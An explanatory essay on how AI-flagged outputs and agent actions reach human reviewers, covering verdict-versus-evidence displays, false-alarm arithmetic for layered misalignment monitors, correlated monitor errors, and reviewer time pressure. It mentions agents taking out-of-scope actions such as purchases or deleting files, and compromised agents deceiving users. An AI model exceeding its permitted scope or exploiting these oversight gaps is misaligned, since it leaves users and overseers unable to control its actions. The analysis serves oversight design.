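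The effect of showing a verdict depends heavily on how often the AI is right in the cases people receive. Compared with working unaided, seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy by 16 or 17 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. For a set of sentences where the AI is right 60.5% of the time, this comes to a net gain of two or three points. If people responded the same way on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI is right 87.7% of the time, the net gain would be about 12 points.

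The experiment therefore tested verdicts where they were weakest, as supporters of recommendations could point out. But anyone who could rely on the AI for the easier sentences would have little reason to show them to a person. Jain and colleagues found that people who rated the whole set did not beat the AI alone, even with help.

### A confidence figure is not a risk score

The closest match to a score-only display would be a confidence figure with no verdict, and at least one of the nine displays must have shown this. The three parts that the researchers varied can appear in seven combinations, and the experiment used six. Those six included all four combinations with a verdict, so they also included two of the three without one. Only one of those three lacks a confidence figure.

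Raters probably saw the figure alongside evidence and reasoning, because the instructions told them to read it as the chance that the information in the write-up had led the AI to the right verdict. If so, they saw much more than a bare score. The reasoning in the paper's sample write-up includes "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C", which leaves little doubt about the verdict. Overall, displays of this type did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no help. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was somewhat lower than with no help, though not significantly.

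A confidence figure also means something different from a risk score. The "60%" shown to an anaesthetist in Utrecht was the chance that the patient would be sick, while "60%" on the fact-checker's display is the chance that the AI's verdict is right. The chance that the sentence is inaccurate is therefore 60% if the verdict is "inaccurate" and 40% if it is "accurate". Without the verdict, a rater can't tell which applies and learns only that the AI is unsure.

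The confidence figure always fell between 50% and 62% on the 280 hard sentences, so it did little to distinguish the harder cases from the easier ones.

A risk score such as "40% chance that this sentence is wrong" would give the same information as the verdict "accurate" with 60% confidence, but without stating a conclusion. None of the nine displays showed such a score, so the study didn't test whether changing the wording alone would reduce over-reliance. In the crisis hotline experiment, removing the conclusion made people less likely to follow the model, whether or not its advice was biased.

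Another fact-checking experiment is inconclusive. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared showing only an AI's numerical certainty with explaining its verdict or its uncertainty. Participants in every group could open the documents the AI had used, so nobody had to rely on the number. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information.

The display that did best at DeepMind showed people evidence they would otherwise have had to find themselves. Evidence is neither a score nor a recommendation, so the clinical debate only partly applies to it. The doctors and nurses in the CONCERN trial could similarly look up the factors behind a patient's coloured icon, but the anaesthetists in Utrecht could not do this.

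### When the raters had more practice

In a later round, DeepMind's researchers recruited from the same pool, whose members had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided individuals correctly rated 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3%.

Evidence no longer made a clear difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence figure, were less accurate than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%, P = 0.004). The same display without the confidence figure had no clear effect. Raters in every group were still more accurate than the AI on these sentences.

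Scores may have improved partly because weaker raters dropped out, not only because of practice. Either way, the change in what helped the raters makes sense. The AI was right on only six in ten of the hard sentences, so the better people are without it, the more accuracy they lose by following it.

This matters for companies because their reviewers do the job every day, and a display that helps in the first hour may be useless or harmful a few months later. The finding also goes against the case for score-only displays in one respect, because adding a number to the verdict and reasoning did not make experienced people more careful and may have made them less careful.

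Checking isolated sentences is still an unusually simple task. Each sentence has a settled answer, the rater can often find the evidence online, and the situation doesn't change while the rater is thinking. Someone reviewing an agent's actions may have none of these advantages.

### How flagged outputs reach people at AI companies

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The other three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In the final stage, called "human response", people are meant to intervene before an incident escalates.

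Unlike an anaesthetist looking at a percentage, a person at the end of this chain presumably gets findings as well as a score, because software has already investigated the case. The DeepMind study suggests that the form of those findings may matter. Showing the person the relevant lines of the log resembles the evidence display, while showing a conclusion with supporting arguments resembles the display that misled raters whenever the AI was wrong.

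OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "blocking safeguards" alongside monitoring, so a reviewer may be looking at something that software has already stopped. The reviewer then decides whether to let it continue, and a delay has different consequences than it would if the software had not stopped it.

Other reviews concern a pattern of behaviour rather than a single output. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can use users' responses to search real conversations for failures that nobody had thought to test for. The person reviewing the results can compare many examples and decide to change the model, which is closer to the work of a hospital's safety team than to that of a doctor with one patient.

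Reviewers also have more to check than before. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the agent's full sequence of actions and gave users more visibility and control.

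*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the sequence matters because a single action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email. A reviewer who sees only "send email" can't know that the attachment contains the list. A risk score for the email would miss this too if the monitor also saw only that action.

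OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring during training and monitoring during internal deployment as separate activities. One display is unlikely to suit both, because a reviewer who confirms a problem in training may need to change how the model learns, while one who confirms a problem in deployment may need to stop an agent within minutes.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

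In the Utrecht trial, more than 40% of patients were sick after surgery. Bad outputs from an AI system may be far rarer. If so, a flag from an equally accurate risk score would more often be a false alarm.

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad. The monitor flags 90 of those and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so the share of flags that are real is

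90/(90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

The monitor performs well by most standards, but about 92 of every 100 cases it sends to a reviewer are harmless. The other ten bad outputs never reach the reviewer.

A second monitor can help a great deal, but only if it makes different errors from the first. In the table, the second monitor catches 90% of the bad outputs that the first one flagged.

| Out of 100,000 outputs | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
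|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Also flagged by a second monitor that repeats 1% of the false alarms | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Also flagged by a second monitor that repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The third row assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. The fourth row may be more realistic when the monitors are language models reading the same log, because both will often flag the same actions. Adding the kind of layers OpenAI describes therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will see mostly real problems.

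When only about 8% of flagged outputs are harmful, it is hard to design a recommendation. Blocking every flagged output prevents 90 bad outcomes but also causes 999 needless blocks, so it is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless block. That is easily true for serious harms. But a reviewer who sees "block" on every flag will find that the output was harmless 11 times out of 12. Doctors learn to dismiss alerts like these, and the reviewer may do the same even though the recommendation is correct on average.

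A risk score could help here by showing which flags are riskier. If some flags have a 2% risk and others 60%, a reviewer can spend more time on the 60% ones. This requires the monitor to be calibrated to the company's actual base rate, not to that of a test set full of bad examples.

The reviewer's own mistakes also matter more at low base rates. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 75% of bad outputs and 75% of good ones, roughly as well as DeepMind's unaided raters did on average. Of the 1,089 flagged outputs, this reviewer would block about 68 bad ones and 250 good ones, so only about a fifth of the blocked outputs would be bad. The reviewer would also let about 22 bad outputs through.

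Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a reviewer. Someone who allowed every flagged output without reading it would be right 92% of the time, much better than 75%, but would miss every output that should have been stopped.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Users of AI agents do similar reviewing when the agent asks permission before it acts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks the person had assigned and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

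People in one group had to allow or deny every action. In another group, a language model allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven that were out of scope, to the person. Each prompt described the action in plain language, without a score or a recommendation.

People who decided on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones (96 of 238). Those who saw only the referred actions approved 46% of the out-of-scope ones (142 of 308). With groups of 34 and 44 people, the difference could easily be chance. But 70% of the referred actions were out of scope, compared with 39% of all actions, so if people had treated a referral as a warning, they should have approved a smaller share of the out-of-scope actions.

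The model's referral was a warning, but it wasn't displayed as one, so people had to infer possible trouble from being asked at all. The study didn't test whether showing a risk score or a recommendation to deny would have made them more careful.

Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as out of scope, but 88% of the people who decided on everything approved it, and many users would welcome the call. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% and 40%. The remaining approvals include letting the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

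Only the user knows whether they want travel insurance, so they have outside information that no monitor can match. An office worker reviewing the same purchase for a company would have to guess. An approval that is a good decision by the user can therefore be careless when it comes from a flag reviewer.

Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. This group is harder to compare with the others, because people saw only the prompts that their own rules produced and the researcher recruited some of them later. Still, people who ask to review an action evidently don't always review it sceptically.

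Prompts work even less well when they are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users had turned off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information people needed.

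One such prompt is for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. A recommendation to approve it would give users nothing more to check, and a risk score would at best lead them to open the file. A description of what the command will do to their files would be more useful than either.

These reports come from people whose agents had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often approval prompts fail. But they show that a prompt may fail before it matters whether it displays a score or a recommendation.

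*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied software practitioners, who should understand such commands better than most people. They oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, watching the work or checking the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and their available time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a company shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

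It also recommends that tools make the consequences of an action clearer, including whether the user can reverse it. This helps the user estimate M, the harm from a missed case in the threshold formula. Deleting a file does little harm if the user can restore it, and perhaps a great deal if they can't. A risk score alone leaves this out, and a recommendation includes it only if the designer has thought of it.

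### Time, feedback and convincing mistakes

The display that helped most at DeepMind also takes time to use. Unaided raters in the first experiment completed about 25 sentences an hour, while raters who saw search results and evidence in a follow-up experiment completed about 15. The second group had harder sentences, so the evidence explains only part of the difference. But every display that Jain and colleagues tested slowed people down, and those with evidence or search results slowed them a lot.

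People approving an agent's actions went much faster. In Yan's study, those who decided on all 18 actions took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Those who saw only the ten referred actions were more deliberate, taking about 12 seconds per action, but still had hardly any time to investigate.

A flag reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds per case. That is less than unaided raters took to check a single sentence, and an agent's log can run to thousands of lines. Reviewers need time to read evidence for it to help, so the DeepMind result may not hold at this pace. A recommendation might then work better, as it did for busy anaesthetists, though reviewers would also be less likely to notice its errors. None of the DeepMind experiments limited the time per sentence, so they can't show which works better under this time pressure.

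Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A reviewer who has 96 seconds to check an unfamiliar log is plausibly in that position, whichever display the company chooses.

Reviewers also need feedback to learn how far to trust a score. An anaesthetist could in principle visit the recovery room and ask which patients had been sick, but the Utrecht doctors got one email after a year. Someone reviewing flagged AI actions may get even less feedback. Nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, and an allowed action that seems to go well may still cause harm that is delayed or hidden in code that no one reads for months.

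DeepMind's raters seem to have improved without regular feedback on their ratings, which is somewhat encouraging. But they could usually correct themselves by finding the answer on the web while they worked, which a reviewer with only the log can't do. Cases with known answers are a partial substitute. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and a company could give its reviewers the same cases.

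The third difference is that an AI's mistakes can be convincing, and medicine is no guide here. Nausea is unpleasant, and patients can report it whether or not anyone predicted it. But a false sentence can read as well as a true one, and someone who believes it has no reason to complain. Sheahan's approach of learning from users' responses therefore yields less information in such cases.

Training can make this worse. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable ratings may reward answers that look good but aren't. The mistakes that survive such training will tend to be ones that raters missed, so later reviewers may find them unusually hard to spot.

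An AI assistant may fail on the same cases as the reviewer it is helping. Unaided raters at DeepMind were right on 71.3% of the hard sentences that the AI judged correctly, but on only 61.5% of those it misjudged. Some sentences were evidently difficult for both, and raters who consulted the AI on those sentences got a wrong verdict.

A person watching an agent may not recognise a problem while it is happening. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites Li and colleagues (2026), who showed that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is used to deceive them. It also cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who found that overseeing agents that operate a screen helped people avoid manipulative interfaces, but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.
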